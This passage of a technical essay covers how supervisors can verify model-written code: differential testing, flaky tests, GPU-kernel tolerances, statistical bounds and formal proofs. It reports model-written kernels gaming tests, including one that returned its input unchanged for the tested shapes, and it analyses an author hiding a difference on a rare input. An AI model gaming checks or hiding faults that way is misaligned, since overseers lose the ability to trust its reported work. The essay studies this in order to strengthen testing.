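Missing dependencies and hardware are often a practical problem. Huang and colleagues traced many of their remaining failures to missing system libraries, unsuitable hardware and services that the tests could not reach. Their system does not handle projects that need graphics processors, passwords or several connected services. SetupX fully set up 6 of 22 combinations of connected projects. Better agents, rented hardware and access to the right accounts would make it possible to run much of this code. The agents' failures on *DeployBench* were not due to impossible tasks, because Wang and colleagues wrote a working setup script for each one. But they had excluded projects that they could not get running themselves. Better engineering will not recover a package or dataset if its only copy is gone.

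Some programs take actions that nobody can undo, such as transferring money or moving a machine. A harness can intercept each action before it happens and compare what the two programs were about to do. This works well if the action is the program's last step. If later steps depend on the outcome, the harness also needs a simulation of the outside world, which may be wrong in the same ways as any other stand-in. A harness can therefore test most of the program, but how well it tests the later steps depends on the simulation.

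When a full run takes too long or costs too much, testers can shorten it. One *DeployBench* task uses a shortened experiment with AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It has 64 training examples and three training steps, and still runs the method's main components within minutes. That is enough to show that the software works, but it is weaker evidence that two versions are equivalent, because a difference might appear only after thousands of steps. Testers can reach some later differences by saving the reference's state partway through a long run and starting both programs from there, if the programs store their state in compatible forms. Cheaper computing will also help, but some runs will always be too expensive to repeat for many inputs.

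In 1982, Elaine Weyuker, co-developer of the pseudo-oracle, used the term "non-testable" for programs whose correct output nobody can determine, at least in practice. A simulation of the climate a century from now is one example. If a language model has rewritten an existing simulation, testers can still check the rewrite by comparing its output with the original's. For a new simulation, they can test simplified cases with known answers, but improving the harness won't give them the correct answer to the full problem.

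Programs with random outputs need a different kind of comparison, which the next section covers. If the code cannot run at all, a supervisor may have to fall back on a model judge that only reads the code and makes errors at the rates described earlier.

### Qualities that outputs do not show

Even a perfect comparison of behaviour misses much of what makes code good. Regehr lists several aspects of code that have no good executable oracle, meaning a program that can check them automatically. These include architecture, modularity, maintainability, duplicated code, unnecessary complexity and the polish of a user interface. In one case, an agent added an elaborate system for coordinating parallel threads to a tool that uses only one thread. Such extra code may not change any output, but it adds maintenance work.

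This matters especially for refactoring, which is meant to improve the code itself. A differential test can find a change in behaviour but does not measure the improvement. Metrics for modularity exist, but Regehr doubts that they would give an agent useful feedback. The developer of JustHTML, a program that reads web pages, had an agent build it against a large existing test suite. The agent produced a poor architecture, and the developer had to guide it through the restructuring by hand.

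A harness can, however, measure speed. The optimisation steps in the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote barely improved the code it produced. Regehr suggests counting the instructions that the compiled programs execute and comparing the total with the count for GCC with optimisations off. The instruction count would be another observed channel.

Fuzzers find many security flaws, but Regehr notes that they may miss others, such as the misuse of a cryptographic library. For example, a program might encrypt every file with a fixed key written into its code. It would still decrypt each file correctly, so a test that compared the decrypted files with those from a secure version would find no difference. A check for fixed keys could catch this flaw, but only if someone thought to write one.

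## Programs whose output varies from run to run

If the reference program removes duplicates from a list with `list(set(xs))`, it may return the words "pear", "fig" and "plum" in a different order from one run to the next. Python arranges the items of a set by their hashes, which are numbers it calculates from the items, and each new Python process uses a new random value when calculating the hashes of text. A harness that runs this program twice on the same input and compares the lists item by item will therefore often report a difference.

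The problem is easy to overlook. Small positive integers always have the same hash, so a test that uses only small numbers won't reveal it. A harness that makes both calls in one Python process won't reveal it either, because the random value stays the same within that process.

A non-deterministic program can behave differently on the same input from one run to the next. If r is non-deterministic, one input with r(x) ≠ c(x) does not refute a claim of equivalence, because r(x) does not have a single value.

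### Sources of variation

| Source | Example | How a harness can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | The program shuffles a deck of cards | Start the random generator from the same seed |
| The clock | A report includes the time of its creation | Supply a fixed time |
| Hash order | The program lists the items of a set | Fix Python's hash seed |
| Thread scheduling | Two threads update the same counter | Use one thread, or replay one schedule |
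| Floating-point order | Threads add their results to a total as they finish | Force one order of addition |
| Outside services | An exchange rate changes between two requests | Replay a recorded response |
| Calls to a language model | The program asks a model for a summary | Replay a saved reply |

The order of addition can change the result because computers round after each step. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

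Language models often write tests that overlook such variation. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had two models add tests to four database systems, then looked for flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code has not changed. Of the 115 flaky tests they inspected, 72 depended on an order that was not guaranteed. This cause may be less common in other software, since a database can return rows in any order unless the query specifies one.

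The models also copied flaky checks from existing tests. When Berndt and colleagues planted one in the original test files, it reappeared in two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database, and in half of those for the open-source MySQL. A model that writes a harness from a project's own tests may therefore copy their flakiness.

### Running the reference against itself

Before comparing a candidate with a non-deterministic reference, a tester should compare the reference with itself. Any difference between the reference's runs is noise, and the frequency of these differences gives a baseline for judging the candidate.

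Twitter's (now X's) *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that compares old and new versions of web services. Diffy sends each request to two copies of the old code and one copy of the new code. Over many requests, it measures how often the old copies disagree with each other and how often the new copy disagrees with an old one. If the two rates are about the same, it ignores the new copy's disagreements. Ignoring only the requests on which the old copies disagree would leave some false alarms. For example, if each response contained a random true-or-false value, the old copies would agree on half of the requests, and the new copy would give the other value on half of those, so 25% of all requests would still cause a false alarm.

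This rule can miss a real change. If the old code returns "true" half the time, a new version that always returns "true" differs from an old copy on half the requests. The two old copies differ from each other equally often, so Diffy would ignore the change. Counting how often each version returns "true" would reveal it.

Self-comparison also needs enough runs. If the reference behaves unusually in 1% of runs, 20 runs have an 82% chance of showing nothing unusual.

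### Fixing the source or changing the comparison

The simplest remedy is to hold the source of variation fixed, as in the table above. The harness has to do this separately for each program, as Agarwal, Garg and Singhal found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026). Their harness compared neural-network programs that start from random weights. Until they reset the seed immediately before creating each program, the reference and the candidate received different weights, so three correct candidates appeared to have errors of 140%.

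A shared seed helps only if both programs use the random numbers in the same way. Two correct shuffling programs, one working from the top of the deck and the other from the bottom, can produce different decks from the same seed. A single seed also tests only one possible behaviour. A candidate that takes the first item of a set may match the reference under one hash seed but not another, so a tester should treat the seed as part of the input and try several.

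When the source of variation is hard to control, the harness can normalise the outputs before comparing them, for example by sorting both lists or replacing every timestamp with the same text. But normalising discards information. Sorting would hide the fault in the first section's candidate, which returned items in ascending order instead of order of first appearance, and replacing timestamps would hide a time zone error.

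Some tasks allow several right answers that no simple normalisation makes equal. For a shortest-route program, the harness can check that each answer is a real route and has the minimum length. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to code that randomly picks a language model's next token (a word or part of a word). If the settings allow only the 50 most probable tokens, for instance, the code fails as soon as it picks any other token. But a program that always picked the most probable token would pass this check, even though its choices should vary.

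A tester can also check properties that every correct output must have. Softmax, a common step in neural networks, turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so the harness can check the sum without knowing the correct fractions. A sum that differs from 1 by more than rounding error proves that the program is wrong, but an incorrect program can still pass, for example by giving every item an equal share.

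### Comparing distributions

If variation is part of what a program should do, equivalence means that both programs produce each output with the same probability. Write P(r(x) = y) for the probability that the reference returns y on input x. The two programs are equivalent if, for every valid input x and every possible output y,

P(r(x) = y) = P(c(x) = y)

This must hold for each input separately. A program that succeeds only on input A and another only on input B have the same average success rate over the two inputs but are not equivalent.

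Total variation distance, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the tester records only whether each run succeeds, two programs that succeed 50% and 51% of the time have a distance of 0.01. Xing and colleagues run a token-choosing program many times and reject it if the distance between its observed choices and the correct distribution is too large. They can calculate the correct distribution from the input, so they need to sample only one program. When neither distribution is known, the tester has to sample both programs.

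Small differences are expensive to detect. Suppose the programs succeed with probabilities p and q. A tester wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. By the standard approximation, the number of runs needed for each program is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For 50% and 60%, this gives about 385 runs of each program. For 50% and 55%, it gives about 1,560, and for 50% and 51%, about 39,000. If each run calls a language model and costs one cent, the last comparison costs nearly $800 for a single input.

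Testing many inputs further increases the number of runs needed. If each of 1,000 inputs has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two equivalent programs would produce about 50 false alarms. Dividing the 5% among the inputs keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but each program then needs about 120,000 runs per input to detect the difference between 50% and 51%.

Most programs have more than two possible outputs. Let n be the number of possible outputs, and suppose the tester wants to distinguish identical distributions from ones at least ε apart. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the number of samples required, up to a constant factor, is the larger of

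n^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2) / ε²

They measured distance as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, but this changes only the constant factor. With a million possible outputs and ε = 0.1, the first expression is about 215,000 and the second is 100,000. The number of samples needed grows more slowly than the number of outputs. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) explains where the n^(2/3) comes from. In the hardest cases, the two distributions agree on all the common outputs and differ only on rare ones, which seldom appear more than once in a small sample.

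*Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) adds the permitted chance of a wrong verdict to the formula for the number of samples. The number depends on this chance only through logarithms, so reducing the chance from 10% to 0.01% requires at most four times as many samples. This makes it practical to require high confidence on each of many inputs. The test may still miss a distance smaller than ε.

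These bounds offer little help with programs that write free text, because the number of possible outputs is almost unlimited. A tester can instead compare one feature, such as how often the answer is correct, but the programs may still differ in ways that feature does not capture.

### A filter for unstable tests

Testers can rarely run a program tens of thousands of times, so they use simpler rules. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) presents PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that distinguish a model-written patch from the official fix. To remove flaky tests, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test if all 20 runs pass with one patch and at least one run fails with the other.

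If a test fails at random 5% of the time, regardless of the patch, and the runs are independent, each patch has a 0.95²⁰, or 0.358, chance of passing all 20 of its runs and a 0.642 chance of failing at least one. PatchDiff keeps the test when one patch passes every run and the other does not. Either patch could be the one that passes, so PatchDiff keeps this worthless test with probability 2 × 0.358 × 0.642, about 46%.

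The risk is greatest, at 50%, for tests that fail about 3.4% of the time. It drops to 2% for tests that fail 20% of the time, because the test will almost certainly fail at least once on both patches. The risk also grows with the number of tests, and PatchDiff asks for ten test files for each of up to ten functions. If three of the tests for a patch each fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 84%.

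A stricter rule lets through fewer flaky tests but misses real faults that appear only on some runs. The table gives the chance that each rule keeps a test. The last two columns cover a test that always passes with the official fix and fails intermittently with the other patch, perhaps because two threads sometimes interfere.

| Runs with each patch | Required result | Fails 5% of the time with both | Fails 10% with one patch only | Fails 30% with one patch only |
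|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All pass with one patch, at least 1 fails with the other | 46% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 20 | All pass with one patch, at least 5 fail with the other | 0.2% | 4% | 76% |
| 20 | All pass with one patch, all fail with the other | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | Both pass with one patch, both fail with the other | 0.5% | 1% | 9% |
| 200 | All pass with one patch, at least 1 fails with the other | Under 0.01% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

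DiffTestGen, described earlier, runs each version twice. This takes little compute and removes most flaky tests, but it also discards most intermittent faults. With 200 runs, the original rule does well in every column but takes ten times as much compute. It would still keep 46% of the tests that fail 0.5% of the time with both patches, so extra runs only move the problem to rarer failures.

Wang and colleagues used a different rule for the projects' existing tests. If a test passed with the official fix and failed with the model's patch, they reran it 20 times with the official fix only. A test that fails 5% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting through this check, because it must also fail on its one run with the model's patch. For the same reason, the rule would usually miss a real fault that appears in 10% of runs.

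All these figures assume independent runs. If the harness finishes every run with one patch before starting the other, a change in the machine's load or a change of date could make the test pass all 20 runs with the first patch and fail all 20 with the second, and even the strictest rule would keep the test. Alternating between the patches makes this much less likely.

### Tolerances for numerical code

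Numerical programs need a looser comparison even when each gives the same result every time, because a correct rewrite may round differently. Much of the recent evidence comes from GPU kernels, which are small programs that run a calculation on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, asks language models to write faster versions of 250 programs that use PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It accepts an output o as equal to the reference output r if every number in it satisfies

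|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|

Here atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is one that grows with the size of the reference value. According to Agarwal and colleagues, KernelBench now sets both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) uses relatively large tolerances to leave room for faster, less precise number formats.

Unlike equality, agreement within a tolerance is not transitive. If B is close enough to A and C is close enough to B, C may still be too far from A. A model that rewrites a kernel ten times could pass every comparison with the previous version and still produce output far from the original's, so each version should be compared with the original.

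Developers mostly choose tolerances by hand. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in the Liger library allows an absolute error of 10,000. Another, in the vLLM library, set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 for most of its cases and missed a bug that made the code read from the wrong place in memory.

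A fixed error allowance is most likely to pass wrong outputs when the correct values are small. One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the correct outputs average about 0.0000025. With an allowance of 0.01, an output of all zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that all-zero outputs pass on 4 of the first 60 problems at 16-bit precision.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, two model-written kernels passed this softmax test without computing softmax correctly. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It appeared to be 1.7 times as fast as the reference, and they treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times as fast. Checking the row sums catches both kernels. Dividing the total error by the size of the correct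 output also catches them, since an output of zeros then has an error of 100%.

### Inputs that hide wrong kernels

Even a strict tolerance can't expose a fault if the inputs never trigger it. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to write ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test used only inputs between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the dimensions used in the test. The kernel passed and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

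Zhang and colleagues now test each kernel on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The extra inputs affected results on 14% of the problems, and the negated copies revealed the most faults. Because the multipliers are fixed, a model with access to them could exploit them as well.

On some KernelBench problems, no choice of input values would have helped the tests catch wrong kernels. One problem took the average of a softmax output, which is the same for every input because the fractions always add up to 1. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) removed 45 of the 250 problems for such reasons. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark's developers later repaired many of them and added an option to draw inputs from a wider range of distributions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*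 (2025) used model-written tests that people had checked to estimate that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

Whether a test exposes a fault can also depend on the size of the input. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted a typical mistake in a softmax kernel. Kernels process rows in fixed-size blocks and fill any unused places in the last block. The filler should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum that softmax divides by, but the faulty kernel used zero, which adds 1 for each unused place. The fault had no effect at a row length of 256, which fills the block exactly, but it did at a length of 3. The kernel failed none of ten tests at regular sizes and six of ten at irregular sizes.

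Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, looked for such faults in 2,638 model-written kernels that another system had already accepted. Their checks rejected 1,487 kernels that passed KernelBench's original test, while only 14 passed their checks but failed the original test. They report that 39.5% of the kernels were wrong in ways that no tolerance would make acceptable.

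That figure depends heavily on which inputs count as valid. Most of these kernels failed because they turned infinities or "not a number" (a marker for an undefined result) into ordinary numbers when the reference did not. Without the check for this, the share falls to 8.7%. A company that never passes such values to a kernel might reasonably ignore the difference, but it can matter in training, where these values are often a sign of an error.

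Shah and Shrestha also ran each kernel five times on the same input and compared the results byte by byte. The output of at least 126 kernels varied. A kernel that adds numbers in whatever order its threads finish can fail this check even if every result is accurate.

### Setting a better tolerance

One way to set a tolerance is to measure the errors of a kernel known to be correct. Sarkar's *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) takes the largest error from each passing run, finds the level that 95% of runs stay below, and multiplies it by 1.5. The hand-picked tolerances were up to 2,184 times looser. The new ones raised detection of planted faults from 73.2% to 82.4% of test cases, but also produced 20 false alarms in 1,882 cases with correct kernels.

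Shi tried the same method on other kernels, using PyTorch as the reference, and it rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs, partly because a kernel's legitimate error depends on its input. For example, adding large positive and negative numbers that nearly cancel leaves a small answer with a relatively large rounding error. For one 16-bit kernel, Shi found that the tolerance needed to accept every correct run varied 20-fold between kinds of input.

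The reference can also be less accurate than the candidate. In one of Shi's examples, the exact answer is about 0.001465. The kernel under test was right to four significant figures, but the 16-bit PyTorch reference returned 0.001816, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of the correct runs from the Liger library, often for this reason. Calculating the reference in 64-bit arithmetic removes most of its error.

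A tester can also derive the tolerance from the calculation. In the worst case, the rounding error of a sum of N numbers grows in proportion to N, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total error typically grows in proportion to √N. For a million numbers, these two growth factors differ by a factor of a thousand. Shah and Shrestha use a √N limit in one of their checks.

Shi's tool, numoracle, uses the actual input to calculate a separate limit on how far each number in the output could reasonably stray. The tester writes the reference as a series of operations and states where a correct kernel rounds and to what precision, but does not specify the order of addition. The tool detected 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances detected between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarm in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on either of two types of graphics processor.

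The method requires more work from the tester. Its limits also assume that rounding errors average out to zero, which can fail on regular inputs such as a row of identical numbers, where the same error repeats. For such cases, numoracle has a stricter mode, but its wider limits can hide faults. For one historical bug, the normal mode detected every 16-bit case of one type, while the stricter mode detected none of them. On some inputs with extreme values, the tool cannot calculate a reliable limit and reports the result as inconclusive.

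## What it shows when two programs agree on every test

If two deterministic programs agree on 1,000 test inputs, how much this shows depends on how the tester chose the inputs and what kind of programs they are.

### The basic bound

Let D be the distribution from which the tester draws inputs, and let δ be the probability that an input from D makes the programs differ. One test misses the difference with probability 1 − δ. If the tests are independent, the probability that m of them all miss it is

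(1 − δ)^m

If the difference rate δ were 0.3%, 1,000 tests would all agree about 5% of the time. So 1,000 tests that all agree support a δ below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For m tests, the limit is roughly 3/m. The table shows how many tests must all agree to support a given limit.

| Difference rate below | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
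| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million |

"95% confidence" means that if the rate were at or above the limit, the two programs would agree on every test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the rate is below the limit. The chance that a particular rewrite is faulty also depends on how common faulty rewrites were before testing. Suppose 10% of a model's rewrites are faulty, and each faulty one differs from the original on 1% of inputs. After 299 agreeing tests, the chance that a rewrite is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If each faulty rewrite differs on only one input in a million, the chance stays at almost exactly 10%.

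The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. The two contest programs described earlier, for example, differ only on strings of exactly 50 characters. If the generator picks lengths evenly from 1 to a million, δ is one in a million. If users' strings are evenly spread between 1 and 100 characters, the programs will differ on 1% of users' inputs. In general, if no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing (here k is 10,000), the difference rate in use is at most kδ.

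Ravuri and Amarasinghe use the same formula to argue that a few hundred random tests are enough in practice, because most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs. That may be true of ordinary mistakes. But GPT-4o wrote the inputs in their experiments, so the formula would at best put an upper bound on how often the two programs differ on inputs that GPT-4o tends to write.

Coverage-guided fuzzing fits the formula even less well, because the fuzzer makes new inputs by altering earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 inputs consisted of 100 groups of ten near-copies, and every input in a group always gave the same verdict. They would count as only 100 independent tests, and the supported limit would rise from 0.3% to 3%. Fuzzing may still find more differences than random sampling, but its count of agreeing tests can't be converted into a difference rate, in real use or elsewhere.

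### Differences on rare inputs

The following candidate differs from its reference on a single 64-bit number.

```python
def candidate(x):
    if x == 7364018825190447213:
        return reference(x) + 1
    return reference(x)
```

There are 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If the two programs differ on only one of them, a billion uniform random tests have about a 5 × 10^-11 chance of including it. Trying every input at a billion tests per second would take 585 years.

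The basic bound still holds because the difference rate is tiny, but it limits only an average over D. Let L(x) be the loss if the programs differ on input x. The expected loss is the sum of D(x) × L(x) over the inputs on which they differ. If the difference arose by accident, there is usually no reason to expect L(x) to be especially large where it occurs. If the program's author chose where to put it, L(x) may be enormous at that input. The author may also be able to influence which inputs arrive in use, in which case the factor k could be as large as 2^64 and kδ would no longer be a useful bound.

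More tests barely help against such an author. Whatever distribution the tester uses over N possible inputs, at least one input has a probability of 1/N or less. An author who knows the distribution can put the difference there, and m tests will find it with probability at most m/N, so a 50% chance of finding it requires at least N/2 tests. An author who doesn't know the distribution can do as well by picking the input at random. Until a test hits that input, the candidate's outputs match those of an equivalent program, so they don't help the tester choose what to test next.

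This argument assumes that the tester sees only outputs. A tester who can read the code above will notice the odd constant immediately.

### When a few random tests are nearly a proof

For some kinds of program, any two that differ at all must differ on many inputs. The standard example is a program that calculates a polynomial using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, where the Schwartz–Zippel lemma guarantees this.

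Let p be a non-zero polynomial of total degree d in n variables, with coefficients in a field, which is a number system that allows division by anything except zero. Choose each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers in the field. Then

Pr[p(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0] ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. To compare programs that calculate polynomials f and g, a tester applies the lemma to f − g.

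Suppose the reference calculates (a + b)(a − b), and a model has simplified it to a² + b². The correct expansion is a² − b², so the programs differ by −2b², which has degree 2. If the tester picks a and b at random from a million integers, one test misses the error with probability at most two in a million, and two independent tests both miss it with probability at most 4 × 10^-12. Without the lemma, one agreeing test would show only that the programs differ on less than 95% of inputs.

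With one variable, the lemma holds because a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For more variables, the proof is by induction. Let k be the highest power of the first variable that appears in p. That power multiplies a non-zero polynomial q in the other variables, whose degree is at most d − k. By the induction hypothesis, q is zero at the random point with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If q is not zero there, p becomes a polynomial of degree k in the first variable alone, and a random value is one of its roots with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

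The lemma covers every non-zero polynomial of the given degree, so an author gains nothing by choosing the difference carefully, as long as the test inputs are unpredictable. However, the tester has to know that both programs calculate polynomials of low degree. The candidate with the 64-bit constant does not. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, the function that equals 1 at K and 0 everywhere else is

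1 − (x − K)^(p − 1)

Its degree is p − 1. If S contains all p numbers, the lemma guarantees only that a random test misses the difference with probability at most (p − 1)/p, which is almost no assurance.

Ordinary 32-bit integers are not a field either, because results wrap around at 2^32. In that arithmetic, 2^31 × x has degree 1 but is zero for every even x. Testers avoid the problem by calculating modulo a large prime.

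Gulwani and Necula adapted the idea to program analysis in 2003 and called it random interpretation. More recently, Mirage, a superoptimiser for machine-learning programs (unrelated to Zhang's simulated services), has used it to compare rewritten programs on random inputs from finite fields. Mirage's guarantee covers programs built from linear operations, division and a limited use of exponentials.

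Freivalds' check uses similar reasoning to test a single answer. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Multiplying A and B again by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Instead, the tester picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and compares the results. This takes only 3n² multiplications.

If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. With every other element of r fixed, at most one of the j-th element's two possible values can make row i of (AB − C)r equal zero, so a wrong C passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Twenty rounds reduce this to less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, those rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

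Here is a small case:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 in place of 50.
- With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the error escapes.
- With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), which exposes it.

Two of the four possible vectors expose the error. A pass applies only to these particular matrices, but the check is fast enough to run on every product the program calculates. The check needs a tolerance when the matrices contain floating-point numbers.

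### Methods that cover more than a sample

Most programs have branches, loops and text, so algebra alone does not help much. Other methods cover whole sets of inputs but handle less code.

| Method | What a clean result guarantees | Code it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random tests | A limit on the difference rate for one distribution | Almost anything that runs repeatably |
| Exhaustive testing | No difference on any input up to a chosen size | Fast programs with few small inputs |
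| Symbolic execution | No difference on the paths explored | Programs with a manageable number of paths |
| Solver-based checking | No difference within fixed number sizes and loop limits | Mostly short functions with simple arithmetic |
| Machine-checked proof | No difference on any valid input, if the formal model is right | Code in a language and with libraries that somebody has formalised |

Exhaustive testing is often practical for small inputs. The generator in the first section produces lists of up to six digits, and there are only 1,111,111 of these. Comparing two functions on all of them takes seconds and shows whether they agree on every such list. If both functions only compare the items with one another, agreement on these lists also implies agreement on every list of up to six integers, because the digits can reproduce any ordering of six numbers. The functions could still differ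 on lists of seven or more.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. At each branch, it follows both sides and records the condition for each. For the candidate above, one path requires x to equal the constant and the other requires it not to. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, then looks on each path for an x that makes the two programs give different outputs. It finds the constant immediately, although a billion random tests would almost certainly miss it.

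The drawback is the number of paths. Thirty independent branches give more than a billion, and a loop adds another path for every possible number of repetitions. *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code* (2011) describes a tool that compares C functions in this way on a finite number of paths, often every path that execution can take for a given input size. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that translates small Linux kernel programs from C to Rust and accepts a translation only if it passes a symbolic equivalence check. Most of the earlier translators that the paper discusses relied on tests.

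A solver can also compare two whole functions. Alive2, which developers of the LLVM compiler framework use to check rewrites, turns both versions into one formula and uses a solver to search for an input that separates them. If the solver shows that none exists, this is a proof, but it covers only one integer size at a time and a fixed number of loop repetitions.

The solver may also run out of time. For whole numbers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that Alive2 could not confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. Its solver breaks arithmetic into operations on individual bits, which hides the simple algebra.

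### Checking a model's explanation

Full formal methods need a precise model of the programming language. A cheaper option is to check the model judge's reasoning. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, do this in three steps:

1. An AI agent searches the code, decides whether two snippets are equivalent and explains its answer.
2. A language model converts the relevant code into a list of simple facts, such as which line defines a variable and which condition controls that line. It also lists which variables in the two snippets correspond.
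3. A logic engine applies fixed rules to these facts. It accepts the snippets as equivalent only if every variable of interest at the end of one has an equivalent in the other.

In one example, two versions of a loop differ only in the order of two conditions. The first reads a character from a string before checking that its position is within bounds, while the second checks the position first. If the starting position is past the end of the string, the first version reads memory that it should not. The agent called the versions equivalent, but the logic engine rejected that claim because the facts showed that different conditions controlled the read. A differential test might have missed the difference, since a stray read often has no visible effect.

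Sistla and colleagues tried the system on 20 pairs using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent was wrong on eight, and the logic engine contradicted six of those answers. Of the agent's 12 correct answers, the engine confirmed nine and contradicted three. One of those three involved a `switch` statement rewritten as a chain of `if` statements, which the engine's rules could not recognise as equivalent.

These results look less impressive when equivalent and inequivalent pairs are counted separately. All six errors that the system caught were inequivalent pairs that the agent had accepted, so a check that rejected every pair would have caught them too. The logic engine rejected all 12 inequivalent pairs, but also five of the eight equivalent ones. The three pairs it accepted were all equivalent, which is encouraging, but three is a very small sample.

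The guarantee also has a gap, because Sistla and colleagues leave checking the facts against the code for future work. If the language model omits a condition from both lists of facts, the logic engine can accept two programs that differ even if all its inferences are valid. Compiler tools could extract many of these facts without a language model.

### Proofs written by models

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq closes this kind of gap by working from a formal definition of what each program does. A person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so the supervisor doesn't need to trust the proof's author. Few projects used to attempt such proofs because they took so much expert work, but by late 2026 language models could write many of them.

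Liao and colleagues built Trivet, in which GPT-5.5 writes Lean proofs about LLVM rewrites. Trivet searches for a proof of correctness and a counterexample at the same time. It proved all 74 valid rewrites in their dataset and refuted 73 of 74 invalid ones. Of the 30 valid rewrites that had fixed integer sizes and no loops, Alive2 proved only 20 within two hours, though it needed less than a second for each of the easy ones.

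A proof can also cover every possible number of loop repetitions, which no number of tests could do. In one example, the original program divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The rewrite divides n by a × b. The model's proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every repetition. Here, the invariant is that the subtractions already made plus those still to come equal n divided by a × b, rounded down. Each repetition makes one of the remaining subtractions, so the total stays the same. When none are left, the count equals the rewrite's answer. For now, Trivet handles only integer code without memory operations, and only loops of one simple shape.

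Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, went further with R2C2, which handles memory, strings and library calls. R2C2 compiles a C program and its Rust translation into LLVM's common intermediate language. An AI agent then writes a Rocq proof that the C program could do everything the Rust program can do. This one-way relation, called refinement, lets the Rust program do anything on inputs for which the C program's behaviour is undefined.

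The evaluation used 519 C programs, averaging 13 lines, that a model had translated. R2C2 proved 486 translations correct and failed on seven because they used unsupported features. It reported counterexamples for the other 26, but only three were genuine. In the other 23, the original C code had undefined behaviour, such as integer overflow, that disappeared during compilation, so the compiled programs differed on inputs that should not have counted. A person still has to review the counterexamples.

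One genuine error affects only strings of more than four billion characters. The C program stores the string's length in a 32-bit integer, so it records a string of 2^32 + 3 characters as having length 3 and copies only three characters. The Rust version also allocates space for three but then loops over the whole string and stops with an error. An ordinary input generator would never produce such a string. The other two errors appear only when the computer runs out of memory.

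Kim and colleagues ran two older tools on the same translations. VERT, which combines random tests with a solver-based check of up to 14 loop repetitions, validated 158 and gave no result for 229. It also reported false counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct. More than half of these came from invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. RustAssure, which uses symbolic execution, validated 147 and gave no result for 298. Neither tool produced a valid counterexample for any of the three real errors.

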